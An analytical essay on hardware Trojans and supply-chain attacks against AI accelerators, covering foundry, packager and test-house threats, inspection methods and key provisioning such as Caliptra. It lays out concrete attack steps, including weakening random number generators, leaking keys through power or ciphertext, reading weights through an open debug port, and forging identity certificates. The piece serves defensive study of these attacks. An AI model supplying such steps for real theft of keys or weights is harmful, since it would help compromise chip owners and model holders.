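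Users have only partial remedies. A user could choose the session key and encrypt it to a long-lived public key of the chip, so that the chip's ephemeral secret no longer matters. This helps only if the matching private key came from a good source, such as a machine outside the chip, whose operator the user must then trust. The memory encryption key would still come from the weak generator unless the user supplied randomness for it too. Other options are to combine random numbers from several chips or to derive keys from manufacturing variation, though a foundry can tamper with those circuits too.

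### Leaking a strong key

A Trojan can also leak keys, without weakening them, to someone who knows what to measure. A chip's power use depends slightly on the data it handles, and researchers have long recovered keys by measuring that power use. A leakage Trojan strengthens this dependence, making the keys easier for the attacker to recover.

According to *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* (2019), the first side-channel Trojan worked with any cipher but needed a moderately large extra circuit, which inspectors could find by photographing the chip. Becker and colleagues instead changed two existing gates in one component of AES, which was built in a style of logic that hides its power pattern. The altered logic used about 120 femtojoules instead of about 67 for one combination of inputs, and its consumption hardly changed for the others. It still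 computed the right answer every time, so no test of its outputs could have exposed the change.

In simulation, someone who knew which combination mattered could easily pick out the correct key, because its predicted power use matched the trace with a correlation of 0.997. Without that knowledge, the common power attacks tested worked no better than they did on the clean version. These were noise-free simulations of a single component, which is much easier than measuring a whole chip.

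In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) made a 65-nanometre chip with four encryption cores and put a key-leaking Trojan into each core. They worked from the finished layout, which is what a foundry receives, and used the procedure that engineers follow for late corrections to a design. The attack took a little over an hour to mount and succeeded on every sample they tested. One rogue employee with the right files and tools could evidently insert a Trojan.

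Power measurements are much noisier on an AI accelerator. If Becker's gates drew their extra 53 femtojoules a billion times a second, they would add about 53 microwatts to a GPU that can draw 700 watts, or roughly one part in 13 million. The attacker can average out the noise over a long session, because the key stays the same while the engine encrypts billions of blocks. But someone has to attach good equipment close to the chip, so power leakage is mainly a threat from a foundry with an accomplice in the data center. GuardNN's threat model excludes power measurements even for an honest chip, so customers have no guarantee of protection against them.

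An attacker needs no measuring equipment to get a key that the chip leaks through its encrypted output. Counter-mode encryption leaves little room for such a leak, because each block of data has exactly one correct ciphertext for a given key, address and version number. Other parts of a session contain values that should look random, such as the public half of a key exchange. A malicious die could put a key there, encrypted for the attacker, and nobody else could tell it from a random value. A 128-bit key fits in one such value. Designers can limit this by using fewer random fields or by letting the user set some of the randomness, but a key exchange can't do without random values.

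### Switching protections off and changing answers

A Trojan that permanently disables a protection risks discovery in ordinary testing, so an attacker would want one that stays dormant until a rare event triggers it. The standard trigger is a digital counter that activates the Trojan after an unlikely sequence. This counter can take dozens of extra gates. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) replaced it with an analog circuit about the size of a single gate.

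A2 contains a tiny capacitor connected to a wire that rarely changes value in normal use. Each change adds a little charge, which leaks away if the wire stops changing. Only rapid, repeated changes fill the capacitor, and a full capacitor flips one stored bit. Yang and colleagues chose the bit that records whether the running program has full privileges. An ordinary program written to trigger A2 could take over the machine.

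The researchers manufactured the processor, and the attack worked in all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary benchmark programs never triggered it. The attack's circuitry took up less than 0.08 percent of the chip's area, and a purely digital version needed 91 cells (the standard building blocks of a digital circuit). The trigger drew at most half a microwatt, well within the 3-microwatt variation in measurements of the processor's power. An attacker could also tune the capacitor so that the trigger works only in some chips or only in the cold, which makes testing even less useful.

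A2 targeted a general-purpose processor, so extending it to accelerators is an inference, though a fairly small one. On an NVIDIA GPU, one flipped bit in the access controls could give another program on the same machine access to the unencrypted memory inside the package. GuardNN has no instruction that exports plaintext, so a Trojan there would need to do more than change a privilege setting. It could, for instance, make the crypto engine pass data through unchanged. In either case the attacker must be able to run work on the chip, which is easy if a cloud provider rents it to the public.

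Yang and colleagues argue that dopant Trojans are easier to catch in testing than A2, because changes to existing transistors leave little scope for an elaborate trigger. This seems right for most circuits but is wrong for a random number generator. A Trojan there needs no trigger, because in normal operation the generator has no correct output for a tester to compare with.

*On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposes detecting this class of attack with circuits on the chip itself. Such circuits make the attack harder, but the same foundry manufactures the detector and can tamper with it, as Becker and colleagues had already pointed out.

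A tampered die could also leak nothing but compute wrong answers. GuardNN's signature proves that an output is correct only if the chip works as designed, and a die with a sabotaged multiplier would produce an equally valid signature. The Trojans described above target keys and privileges, not neural-network arithmetic, so there is less evidence on how well such an attack would work. A customer can check for wrong answers by repeating some of the work on another maker's chip, but rounding differences complicate the comparison, and spot checks will probably miss a Trojan that only a particular input triggers.

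### Comparing a chip with its layout

Becker and colleagues estimate that power measurements can typically reveal a Trojan only if it is no more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the circuit around it. In an H100, which has about 80 billion transistors, the Trojan would have to involve millions of them. The random number Trojan with $n = 32$ alters 896 transistors, four in each of 224 one-bit registers. The method also needs a known-clean chip for comparison, and none exists if the masks themselves contain the Trojan.

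The alternative is to take a chip apart, photograph it with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the layout the designer sent to the foundry. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the most useful public test of this method. The test used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, or *nodes*, which engineers name by a length in nanometres. One part of the team acted as the attacker, and the other had to find the changes without knowing where they were.

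Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which the attacking side could not alter the existing chips, so it changed the design files until they no longer matched. It made ten changes for each chip. In some places the chip then had a logic cell where the file showed only filler, and in the others the chip's logic cell was of a different type from the one in the file. The defending side removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer, and ran software that compared the pictures with the files cell by cell.

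| Node | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Time to photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for people to check by hand. The three changes they missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. They suggested that a better microscope, a cleaner room and better software might prevent such misses.

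Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same pictures by comparing the positions of each cell's *vias*, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots. They averaged over up to 50 copies of each cell to remove noise. They found every change in the original test, including the three at 28 nanometres. But the method cannot distinguish cells that have different functions and vias in the same places. At 28 nanometres, they found five such pairs, mostly an inverter and a buffer, which differ only in whether they flip their input. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one pair each, and the 65-nanometre chip had no exact matches.

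Puschner's attackers picked replacement cells more or less at random, but a careful attacker would choose ones that look like the originals. Dorschel and colleagues made such swaps in the design of a small open-source processor, changing two cells in a 28-nanometre version and three in a 65-nanometre version without moving any wires. The altered processor treats every program as fully privileged. They verified the original designs in simulation and did not manufacture the altered ones. They concede that the change would be noticed as soon as a program tried something forbidden and succeeded, so a practical attack would need a trigger and more swaps.

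They expect the problem to get worse on more advanced chips, which matters here because AI accelerators use nodes well beyond 28 nanometres. That is plausible, since tighter layouts leave less room for variety, but the evidence is thin. It covers only one cell library per node, and the 65-nanometre library had more near-identical pairs than the 40-nanometre one, so the support for a trend comes mostly from the jump at 28 nanometres.

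A designer can counter this by identifying the lookalike cells in advance and not using them. At 28 nanometres, banning the nine cell types involved increased the processor's area by 0.013 percent and its power by 0.022 percent. An attacker can still insert a banned cell, but it will no longer resemble any cell that belongs in the design. Dorschel and colleagues recommend this for every high-security design, and the overhead seems too small to justify leaving it out.

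Dopant changes are a separate problem because they leave the vias alone. Becker and colleagues had assumed that microscopes could not reliably show them. Within a year, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that they could. Regions with different dopants charge up differently under an electron beam and appear lighter or darker, and all four combinations were distinguishable on the test chip. However, telling them all apart requires higher magnification and therefore more pictures. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that an AES core takes 77 pictures at ordinary magnification, and that distinguishing all four combinations could take up to 16 times as many, or about 1,230. Their chip used a 180-nanometre process, far coarser than anything in a modern GPU. Dopant Trojans are therefore detectable in principle, but finding one on a current accelerator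 would be a serious research project.

X-rays may eventually make chips easier to inspect, because they pass through a chip, whereas electron microscopes show only its surface. PSI's *New X-ray world record* describes three-dimensional imaging of a microchip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which could in theory fall to one, according to Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*. However, the 40 hours covered only a tiny sample, and the method needs a particle accelerator as its light source.

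Die size is the main obstacle for all these techniques. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph 0.96 square millimetres at 28 nanometres. An H100 die measures 814 square millimetres, so at that rate one microscope would need about three and a half years, and the H100's much finer features would take longer. An inspector could avoid most of this work by examining only the random number generator and the crypto engine, but would then miss a Trojan in the access controls.

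Designers can also try to make a layout harder to alter, for example by leaving less empty space for something like A2. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2024) reports on a contest between teams that inserted Trojans and teams that hardened layouts, and concludes that better defences are urgently needed. Filling the empty space would not prevent dopant changes or swapped cells, which don't need it.

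Finally, the comparison requires the chip's layout. NVIDIA has its layouts and could use them to check on its foundry, but customers don't have them. Puschner, Dorschel and their colleagues also assume that the design was clean when it left the designer, so a perfect match would not reassure someone who suspects the designer or a firm that supplied one of the circuit blocks.

### How many chips to destroy

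Electron-microscope inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can only take samples. If a fraction $p$ of the chips carries a change, and inspection always recognises it, the probability of finding at least one altered chip among $n$ randomly chosen ones is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For a change on the standard masks, $p$ is 1 and a single chip is enough. A cautious foundry would therefore alter only some of its output, by using a second set of masks for a few wafers. This costs more and involves more people, but it greatly improves the odds of escaping:

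| Share of chips altered | Chance of finding one in 300 samples | Samples needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95 percent | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 percent | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 percent | about 30,000 |

These figures are optimistic because real inspection misses some alterations. Puschner's team overlooked three of the six replaced cells at 28 nanometres. If inspection recognises an altered chip only half the time, the chance of catching a change made to 1 in 100 chips with 300 samples drops from 95 to 78 percent. Inspection cannot detect a swap between two cells that look identical, however many chips the inspectors destroy.

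The designer can improve on random sampling by testing one die from every wafer. A foundry normally uses the same masks across a wafer, so altered dies would probably come in whole wafers, and this approach would catch a change that random samples miss. For a die the size of an H100, it would use up one or two percent of production. The main difficulty is that each die needs several years of microscope time.

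A large customer is worse off than the 3 percent figure indicates. Someone who buys 10,000 accelerators from a supply in which 1 in 10,000 is altered has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one altered chip. A large model runs on several chips, each holding a share of the weights, so one altered chip may expose only part of them. But an operator who moves the model from machine to machine gives that chip a new share each time.

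## When the packaging or test house is compromised

Comparing a die with its layout cannot reveal anything that happens after the die leaves the foundry. The packager receives a finished compute die, whose layout it cannot change, and builds the rest of the accelerator around it. The largest addition on current data-center accelerators is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the compute die. Both rest on an *interposer*, a thin layer of silicon or organic material whose fine wiring joins them. The interposer sits on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board.

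Some packages also contain several logic dies, called *chiplets* when they are designed to be combined. *Chiplet-Based RISC-V SoC with Modular AI Acceleration* (2025) proposes an interposer 30 millimetres square that carries a processor die, two AI accelerator dies and a 16-gigabyte memory stack. A packager assembling this part would handle every wire between those dies.

| Action | Foundry that only prints the compute die | Packager that also tests |
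|---|---|---|
| Redraw the crypto engine or random number generator | Yes | No |
| Swap a die or memory stack | No | Yes |
| Add a component inside the package | No | Yes |
| Tap the wires between dies | No | Yes |
| Read the chip's internal state through test ports | No | Yes, until someone locks them |
| Alter one chosen part | Very hard | Yes |

Both columns apply to a company like TSMC when it prints a die and also mounts it.

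A convincing fake of a modern compute die would need a foundry's help, so a packager would more likely replace the interposer or the memory. NVIDIA's GPUs don't encrypt their memory, so an implant tapping the wires to it would pick up readable weights. The implant would still have to send the weights out, but it could do so slowly, because the same weights cross the wires for every token. At one megabyte per second, sending all 16 gigabytes of Llama-3-8B's weights would take about four and a half hours.

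The packager can also pick one part from a tray and alter it without needing a second set of masks, so random sampling is a poor defence.

Splitting the work does have one benefit, which Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) point out in *2.5D Root of Trust*, a survey mostly of their own earlier work. A foundry that never sees the interposer's wiring has more trouble working out where a Trojan would do the most damage. This helps most when a system has many dies from different sources, but they write that one vendor currently designs nearly all the chiplets in a package and a second company makes them.

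Williams and colleagues also propose using an active interposer to check each die's memory requests against a list of permissions. A passive interposer contains only wires, but an active one also contains the transistors needed for these checks. Active interposers typically use old 65- or 90-nanometre processes, so a trusted domestic factory could realistically make them. On a 64-core processor design, one set of these checks reduced performance by about 4 percent on average. But the packager mounts the interposer and could substitute a different one. The checks also cannot stop a compromised compute die from leaking weights that it has permission to read.

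The compute die could instead check its surroundings. *ChipletQuake* (2025) presents a sensor inside a die that measures the impedance of the package's power network, and reports using it to detect interposer tampering and a hardware Trojan. A packager, unlike a foundry, cannot change the layout of a sensor on the die. However, the demonstration used reprogrammable FPGA chiplets, and the method presumably needs a reading from a clean package for comparison.

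### Scan chains and lifecycle states

A packager that also tests the chip may be able to read its keys without adding anything to it. A chip holds its working state in flip-flops, circuits that store one bit each. For testing, designers link the flip-flops into long *scan chains*. The tester shifts in a pattern one bit at a time, runs the chip for a clock tick, and shifts the result out. This finds broken gates efficiently, but it also lets the tester's operator read every bit in the chain, including a 128-bit memory encryption key if those flip-flops hold one. Testers often reach the chains through the JTAG port, which can also give them control of the chip's processors.

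Chips close this access with *lifecycle states* recorded in fuses. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-center chips, including GPUs, is a well-documented example. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) defines its states, and the alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how a tester moves a part through them. Most moves require a token, which works like a password.

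| State | What the port exposes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Only the lifecycle controller, which accepts tokens | A blank die before testing |
| Test-unlocked | Scan chains, the chip-level debug port and the control processors | Testing, and writing the tokens for later states |
| Test-locked | Only the lifecycle controller | Protecting parts in transit |
| Manufacturing | The chip-level debug port, but not the scan chains or Caliptra's own processor | Writing the root secret and certifying the identity key |
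| Production | Only the lifecycle controller | Normal use |
| Return | Scan chains, debug port and processors | Examining faulty parts |

The root secret here is the *unique device secret* (UDS), a random value in the fuses from which the chip derives its identity keys. The order of the states keeps it away from the scan chains. While the chains are open for testing, the chip has no UDS yet. If someone later puts the part in the return state, the hardware clears its copy of the UDS as debugging opens. Someone can also open a part in the production state for debugging by signing a random challenge with an authorised key, but the hardware erases the secrets first.

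The tokens are a weaker point. The token that takes a part out of the raw state is the same for every chip of a design, so one leak affects them all. Caliptra bases its lifecycle controller on OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust. In the OpenTitan provisioning process that Open Se Cura documents, the wafer tester delivers the unlock tokens to each die in cleartext. A dishonest wafer-test house could keep copies and give them to someone who handles the locked parts on their way to the packager. The parts would hold no UDS to steal, but that person could unlock them into a state that should exist only on a test floor.

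The manufacturing state has a debug mode that also relies on a password-like token instead of a signature. CHIPS Alliance explains that the token keeps this early phase simple, since the phase takes place in an authorised facility. That reasoning fails if the test house is compromised. The damage should be limited, because the hardware wipes the UDS before it checks the token.

### A genuine chip with an open port

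The last step on the test floor moves the part from manufacturing to production. Suppose an operator skips that step on an accelerator that uses Caliptra. The part has a UDS, a valid certificate and circuits that match the layout exactly, but its chip-level debug port is still open. A technician at the data center could then carry out this attack:

1. Record the encrypted memory traffic while a customer loads a model.
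2. Connect to the debug port and halt the chip.
3. Read the memory encryption key out of the crypto engine, or the weights out of the die's own memory.
4. Use the key to decrypt the recording.

The attack needs no Trojan and no flaw in AES. Caliptra locks only its own processor in this state, so the technician's access depends on what the accelerator's designer connected to the port. The attack is cheaper than a foundry attack, and the operator can plausibly call it a mistake.

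Attestation can expose the mistake. At start-up, a Caliptra chip issues a certificate for the key of its first firmware layer. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification, that certificate carries a "not configured" flag if the chip is unprovisioned, a "not secure" flag if it is in the manufacturing state, and a "debug" flag if debugging is unlocked. The chip also mixes its state into the secret from which it derives that key:

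$$C_{\text{firmware}} = \mathrm{HMAC}\big(C_{\text{device}},\ \text{state},\ H(\text{firmware})\big)$$

Here $C_{\text{device}}$ is a secret derived from the UDS, $H$ is a hash function, and HMAC is a keyed hash function. The same chip with the same firmware therefore has different signing keys in manufacturing and in production, so it cannot present one state as the other.

This works only if the customer checks the flags as well as the signature. It also depends on the accelerator's designer, because Caliptra gets its state from signals from the rest of the chip. CHIPS Alliance requires designers to put Caliptra in an insecure state whenever the chip enters a debug state, but Caliptra cannot detect a debug path that the designer forgot to connect to those signals. The specification's scope excludes testing and initialisation after manufacture, as well as attacks that open the package.

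The lifecycle controller's port works in every state, so the vendor could read each part's state when it arrives from the test house, without waiting for attestation. This check takes little effort and catches a skipped step before a customer loads any weights.

### CITADEL and InterPUF

Researchers have also tried to make assembly safe when the test floor itself is hostile. Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks*, propose CITADEL, a subsystem on the die that registers each chip with an online service. Registration uses a *hardware security module* (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine for handling keys, which holds the chip during the process:

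1. The chip computes a 256-bit identifier from physically unclonable functions (PUFs), circuits whose output depends on random manufacturing variation.
2. It encrypts the identifier with a key from the HSM and sends it to the service, which rejects any identifier already on its books.
3. The service registers the chip and supplies it with secrets, such as keys that unlock deliberately scrambled parts of the design.
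4. The HSM moves the chip to its next lifecycle state. Each later move needs a separate 256-bit key.

The test house's staff never see the secrets in readable form, provided that the HSM behaves as specified. Raj and colleagues compare the HSM to a cash machine, in that an attacker can destroy it but cannot corrupt its actions or messages. Relying on the HSM is a narrower assumption than trusting the whole test floor, but the customer must now trust whoever built it and whoever runs the online service.

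CITADEL addresses counterfeiting, overproduction, reverse engineering and the resale of scrapped chips. Raj and colleagues write that addressing malicious implants would require an additional module, although their comparison table lists CITADEL as detecting Trojans. It is safer to rely on the text, which implies that CITADEL offers no protection against a tapped interposer. The subsystem should be small enough to include in an accelerator. It added 10.5 to 17.5 percent to the area of three small test designs, but it occupies only about 0.76 square millimetres at 45 nanometres, less than 0.1 percent of the area of an H100 die.

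Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2026), in *InterPUF*, address swapped dies and altered wiring. They put a PUF in a *reconfigurable* interposer, whose routes can change after manufacture. Pairs of signals race along matched routes, and tiny differences in the wires decide which arrives first. The interposer hashes the stable results into a digest $R^*$. At enrolment, each die ties its identity to that digest:

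$$G_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(ID_i \,\|\, SIG_i \,\|\, R^* \,\|\, \text{tag})$$

$ID_i$ is the die's identifier, $SIG_i$ is its vendor's signature or a secret in the silicon, and the tag marks the enrolment. Later, the interposer and the die run a joint computation that lets the interposer check whether the die can still reproduce $G_i$, without either side revealing its secrets. A die swapped in after enrolment fails this check. The interposer can also repeat the races to look for a route that has become slower, which could mean someone has added a circuit to it.

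The estimated overhead is small, at 5 to 30 microseconds per die and at most 0.23 percent extra area for the interposer's part. But the evidence is thin. Tashdid and colleagues simulated five chips and have not built a prototype, and they acknowledge that reconfigurable interposers are still mostly a research subject.

InterPUF could catch a die swapped further down the supply chain, but it gives little protection against the packager, which performs the enrolment. Enrolment must take place in a trusted environment, yet the design places it at the packaging and test house, on its standard test equipment with an HSM attached. If the packager fits a counterfeit die before enrolment, the system would apparently enrol it, since $ID_i$ and $SIG_i$ never leave the die and nobody else checks them. The design also excludes dies that are malicious by design and relies on the parties following the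 protocol, which a packager that has replaced the interposer's controller would not do.

### What encryption between dies would stop

Encrypting the traffic inside the package is a more direct defense against a tapped interposer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that encrypting all of an H100's HBM traffic would take about 11 percent of its power. This order-of-magnitude estimate multiplies 3,000 gigabytes per second by 75 operations per byte and divides by the chip's $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second. The overhead is substantial but not prohibitive for someone protecting very valuable weights.

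| Packager's attack | Does encryption between dies stop it? |
|---|---|
| Tapping the wires to memory | Yes |
| Fitting a memory stack that keeps a copy | Yes, the copy is ciphertext |
| Changing or replaying stored data | Only with authentication codes and version numbers |
| Putting a relay between two logic dies | Only if each die verifies the other's identity |
| Fitting a malicious logic die that holds a valid key | No |
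| Shipping the part with its debug port open | No |
| Copying a secret on the test floor | No |
| Measuring one die's emissions from another | No |

Encrypting data sent to memory is easier than encrypting data sent between logic dies. Memory only stores what the compute die sends, so the key never has to leave that die. Two logic dies that exchange data must agree on a key, and a relay on the interposer could impersonate each to the other unless both have certified identities. Dies usually get those identities on the test floor, so a customer who encrypts the links because they distrust the packager may still depend on that packager for the keys.

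Emissions are the least proven threat in the table. Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026), in *Spying Across Chiplets*, consider a die with an antenna or similar part that picks up signals from its neighbour. They simulated a 130-nanometre circuit that combines an 8-bit key with an 8-bit input and passes the result through AES's substitution table. A metal plate 50 micrometres square, on a second die 20 micrometres away, picked up enough of the first die's supply current to recover the key from 256 traces. Link encryption would not help, because the signal comes from the encryption circuit itself. Counter mode may even make the attack easier, because the attacker needs to know the inputs to AES and can often predict the counters.

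An attack on a real accelerator would be much harder. Di Natale and colleagues simulated simplified materials and wiring, and left out the capacitors that smooth the power supply. They say their simulations show only that a signal can leak, and they urge caution about its strength. The noise of a whole GPU would make the attack harder still, so a packager would probably find it far easier to leave a debug port open.

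## How a chip gets its secret key, and what a stolen key gives away

An attestation report shows whether a debug port is open, but not whether a key has been copied. Someone who copied a chip's root secret on the test floor can sign anything the chip can sign, and a customer who checks the signature can't tell whether the chip produced it. Whether such a copy can exist depends mostly on how the chip got its secret.

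### Three origins of a root secret

A root secret is a random number, usually 256 or 512 bits long, from which the chip computes its identity keys. In *key injection*, a machine outside the chip generates the number, and factory equipment writes it into the chip's fuses. In *on-die generation*, the chip's own random number generator produces the number while the chip is still in the factory. *Field entropy* is randomness added after delivery, on the buyer's instruction. The chip mixes it with the factory secret to make a new key that the factory never saw.

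| Origin | Who could hold a copy | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Key injection | Whoever runs the generating machine, the tester, or the link between them | Every one of them deletes the secret |
| On-die generation | Nobody, if the chip works as designed | The generator is sound, and no open port exposes the secret |
| Field entropy | The owner, if the owner supplied the bits | The owner enrolls the real chip and not an impostor |

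With on-die generation, nobody has to delete a copy of the key, but the key depends on the chip's random number generator, which a foundry can weaken and customers can barely test. Injected keys come from a key-generating facility, where a laboratory can open and examine the hardware security module (HSM). Injection therefore gives some protection against a dishonest foundry and none against a dishonest test house, while on-die generation does the reverse.

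A vendor could use both sources and combine them with exclusive-or:

$$R = R_{\text{outside}} \oplus R_{\text{die}}$$

Someone who knows only one of the two numbers learns nothing about $R$, provided the other is random. This would defeat a foundry that had only weakened the generator, but not one that had also changed the circuit that combines the numbers, since that circuit could ignore both and use a constant.

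### What Intel, Apple and NVIDIA disclose

Intel's SGX processors, which run protected programs called enclaves, each hold two root secrets. A processor uses the provisioning secret to prove to Intel that it is genuine, so that Intel will certify it for remote attestation. The sealing secret protects data that an enclave saves to disk. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports, from older SGX documentation, that Intel generates a provisioning secret for each processor, burns it into the processor's fuses and keeps a copy in an HSM in a protected data center. Intel does not store the sealing secret.

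This division is sensible because Intel needs a copy of the provisioning secret to recognise its own processors but doesn't need to read customers' files. A thief who stole Intel's database could impersonate any of those processors, but could not decrypt what their enclaves had saved under the sealing secret.

It is less clear where the sealing secret comes from. The usual account is that the processor generates it internally. In a support article, however, Intel states that it burns the randomly generated key into the processor and then "removes all traces of the key from its systems". If the key had never left the chip, Intel would have no traces to remove. The wording may just be loose, but taken literally it means that Intel injects the key and then deletes its own copy, so customers would be relying on that deletion. According to heise online, Intel no longer publishes any documentation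 on the provisioning secret.

Apple gives a much more specific account. Each of its devices has a root key, called the UID, inside the Secure Enclave, a security processor on the same silicon as the main one. Apple (2026) says that since the A9 chip, the Secure Enclave's own random number generator has produced the UID during manufacturing, and software running entirely inside the Secure Enclave has written it to the fuses. It also says that neither Apple nor its suppliers can see or store the UID, and that debugging ports such as JTAG cannot reach it. Users cannot verify any of this, and Apple wrote the software that writes the key. But the account is specific enough that a leaked factory list of UIDs would prove it false.

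NVIDIA's public statements don't establish where the key is generated or whether a copy is kept outside the chip. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the private signing key of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs as fused during manufacturing and never exposed to software, firmware or the host. Like Gu and colleagues' account of the H100, this concerns who can read the key once it is in the chip, so it would be true whether the GPU had made the key itself or an HSM had generated it and kept a copy.

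A chip's certificate normally doesn't show whether its secret was injected or made on the die, because the public key looks the same either way. If NVIDIA published a statement as specific as Apple's, customers would know whether they need to worry about the people who run the key-generating equipment.

### How Caliptra gets its identity

Caliptra, the open-source root of trust whose debug states the test house controls, is the best public example of the whole process. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. NVIDIA engineers helped write the specification, though the H100 is older than Caliptra's first release. In the specification, CHIPS Alliance (2025) calls the random number in the fuses the *UDS seed*. This 512-bit number comes either from the die's own random number generator or from an outside source such as an HSM.

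With on-die generation, the sequence on the test floor runs as follows:

1. The tester puts the chip in its manufacturing state and sets a bit through the JTAG port to request a seed.
2. At the next power-up, fixed code on the chip confirms the state, draws 512 random bits and passes them to the circuit that controls the fuses. The tester then burns the fuses.
3. After a cold start, the hardware decrypts the seed with a built-in *obfuscation key*. The result is the UDS, from which the chip derives its device identity key. The hardware then erases its working copy of the UDS.
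4. At the tester's request, the chip produces a *certificate signing request*, a message that contains its public key and asks the vendor to certify it.
5. The tester forwards the request to an HSM that holds the vendor's signing key. The HSM checks the request and signs a certificate.
6. The tester moves the chip to its production state.

Injection changes only the first two steps. An outside source produces the 512 bits, and the tester writes them into the fuses. Caliptra's first version supported only injection or the chip designer's own method. That limit still applies when a designer uses Caliptra without the larger subsystem that now surrounds it.

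Caliptra's on-die generation is also a little less self-contained than Apple's. Caliptra writes the seed to an address that the accelerator's designer chose when integrating the block, and that address is supposed to belong to the fuse controller. Setting the wrong address, or letting the chip-level debug port read that part of the chip, would expose the seed to the test floor, and Caliptra has no obvious way to detect either mistake.

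The obfuscation key is the second line of defense. Writing $D$ for decryption and $K_{\text{obf}}$ for the obfuscation key,

$$\text{UDS} = D_{K_{\text{obf}}}(\text{seed})$$

A tester who kept a list of seeds would still need $K_{\text{obf}}$ to compute any chip's identity key. CHIPS Alliance lets designers use one $K_{\text{obf}}$ for a whole class of chips, but prefers one unique to each chip, made by a physically unclonable function. A class-wide key is part of the circuit, so the foundry has it in the layout. If a separate company tests the chips, it may know the seeds, but neither company has both the seeds and the key. A company that both makes and tests the chips could have both.

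There is good evidence that a class-wide key can be compromised for the whole class at once. Intel's management engine, a security controller built into its chipsets, also encrypts its fused secrets under a key shared by a chip generation. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* reports extracting the key for each of two generations of low-power processors, Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake, from a single chip of that generation. The attacker still needs each target's encrypted fuse contents, which a dishonest test house could have collected.

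In August 2024, a Positive Technologies researcher said he had also extracted SGX's root provisioning key. Intel (2024) replied that the necessary flaws affect only a few older platforms, that the extracted key was still encrypted, and that even a decrypted key would compromise only one machine. SGX's secrets are different from the management engine's, so the earlier extraction does not by itself refute Intel. But the encryption protects the extracted key only while the key used to encrypt it stays secret, and keys of that kind had already been compromised on two of the platforms Intel names.

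In CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide, the chip attaches an HMAC tag to protect its certificate request, and the HSM verifies the tag before signing. To do this, the HSM must hold the same key as the chip, even though it has had no earlier contact with that chip. The natural way to arrange this is to give every chip of a class the same HMAC key, but then people who know the circuit may also know the key.

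Once the HSM has signed the certificate, the chip's identity is permanent, because the certificate expires in 9999 and the seed in the fuses cannot change. CHIPS Alliance recommends that the vendor run an online service where customers can check whether a certificate has been revoked. Revocation takes the chip's factory identity out of use but does not give the chip a new one.

### Who supplies the seed and who signs

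Caliptra doesn't require the same company to carry out every step. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, distinguish three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who provisions the UDS | Who signs the identity certificate |
|---|---|---|
| A company makes chips for itself | Owner's test equipment | Owner |
| A vendor makes chips for one customer | Vendor's test equipment | Owner, when the chips arrive |
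| A vendor sells on the open market | Vendor's test equipment | Vendor |

In the middle arrangement, the vendor securely sends the certificate requests to the customer and ships the chips without certificates. The customer then no longer has to trust the vendor's certificate authority, because only the customer's signature counts. This arrangement doesn't protect against a copied UDS. If the vendor's test equipment injected the seed, the equipment's operator could impersonate the chip just as well under the customer's certificate.

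A data-center operator that designs its own accelerators can use the top row, although the "owner's test equipment" may still be in a contractor's facility. Someone who rents a GPU by the hour is limited to the bottom row and has no influence over any of it.

### The attacks that CHIPS Alliance acknowledges

CHIPS Alliance describes an ideal factory identity for a chip. Only Caliptra could alter it, and only during manufacturing. Only a genuine Caliptra of the right class could claim it. Nobody could clone it onto another chip or extract the private key. CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra 1.0 does not fully achieve this by itself. For example, an impostor could submit its own certificate request.

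The attack needs no access to any chip's secrets. A technician who controls the computer that carries requests from the tester to the HSM could generate a key pair on a laptop, format the public key as a Caliptra request and send it along with the real requests. The HSM would sign it, giving the technician a genuine vendor certificate for an accelerator that does not exist. The technician could then use the certificate to pose as a real accelerator.

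Caliptra 2.0's HMAC stops this unless the technician also has the HMAC key. Vendors can add two simple checks. Comparing the number of certificates with the number of finished chips would expose an extra request. If the technician instead replaced a real chip's request, the count would be correct, but the real chip's private key wouldn't match its certificate. Asking every chip to sign a random challenge after certification would catch that.

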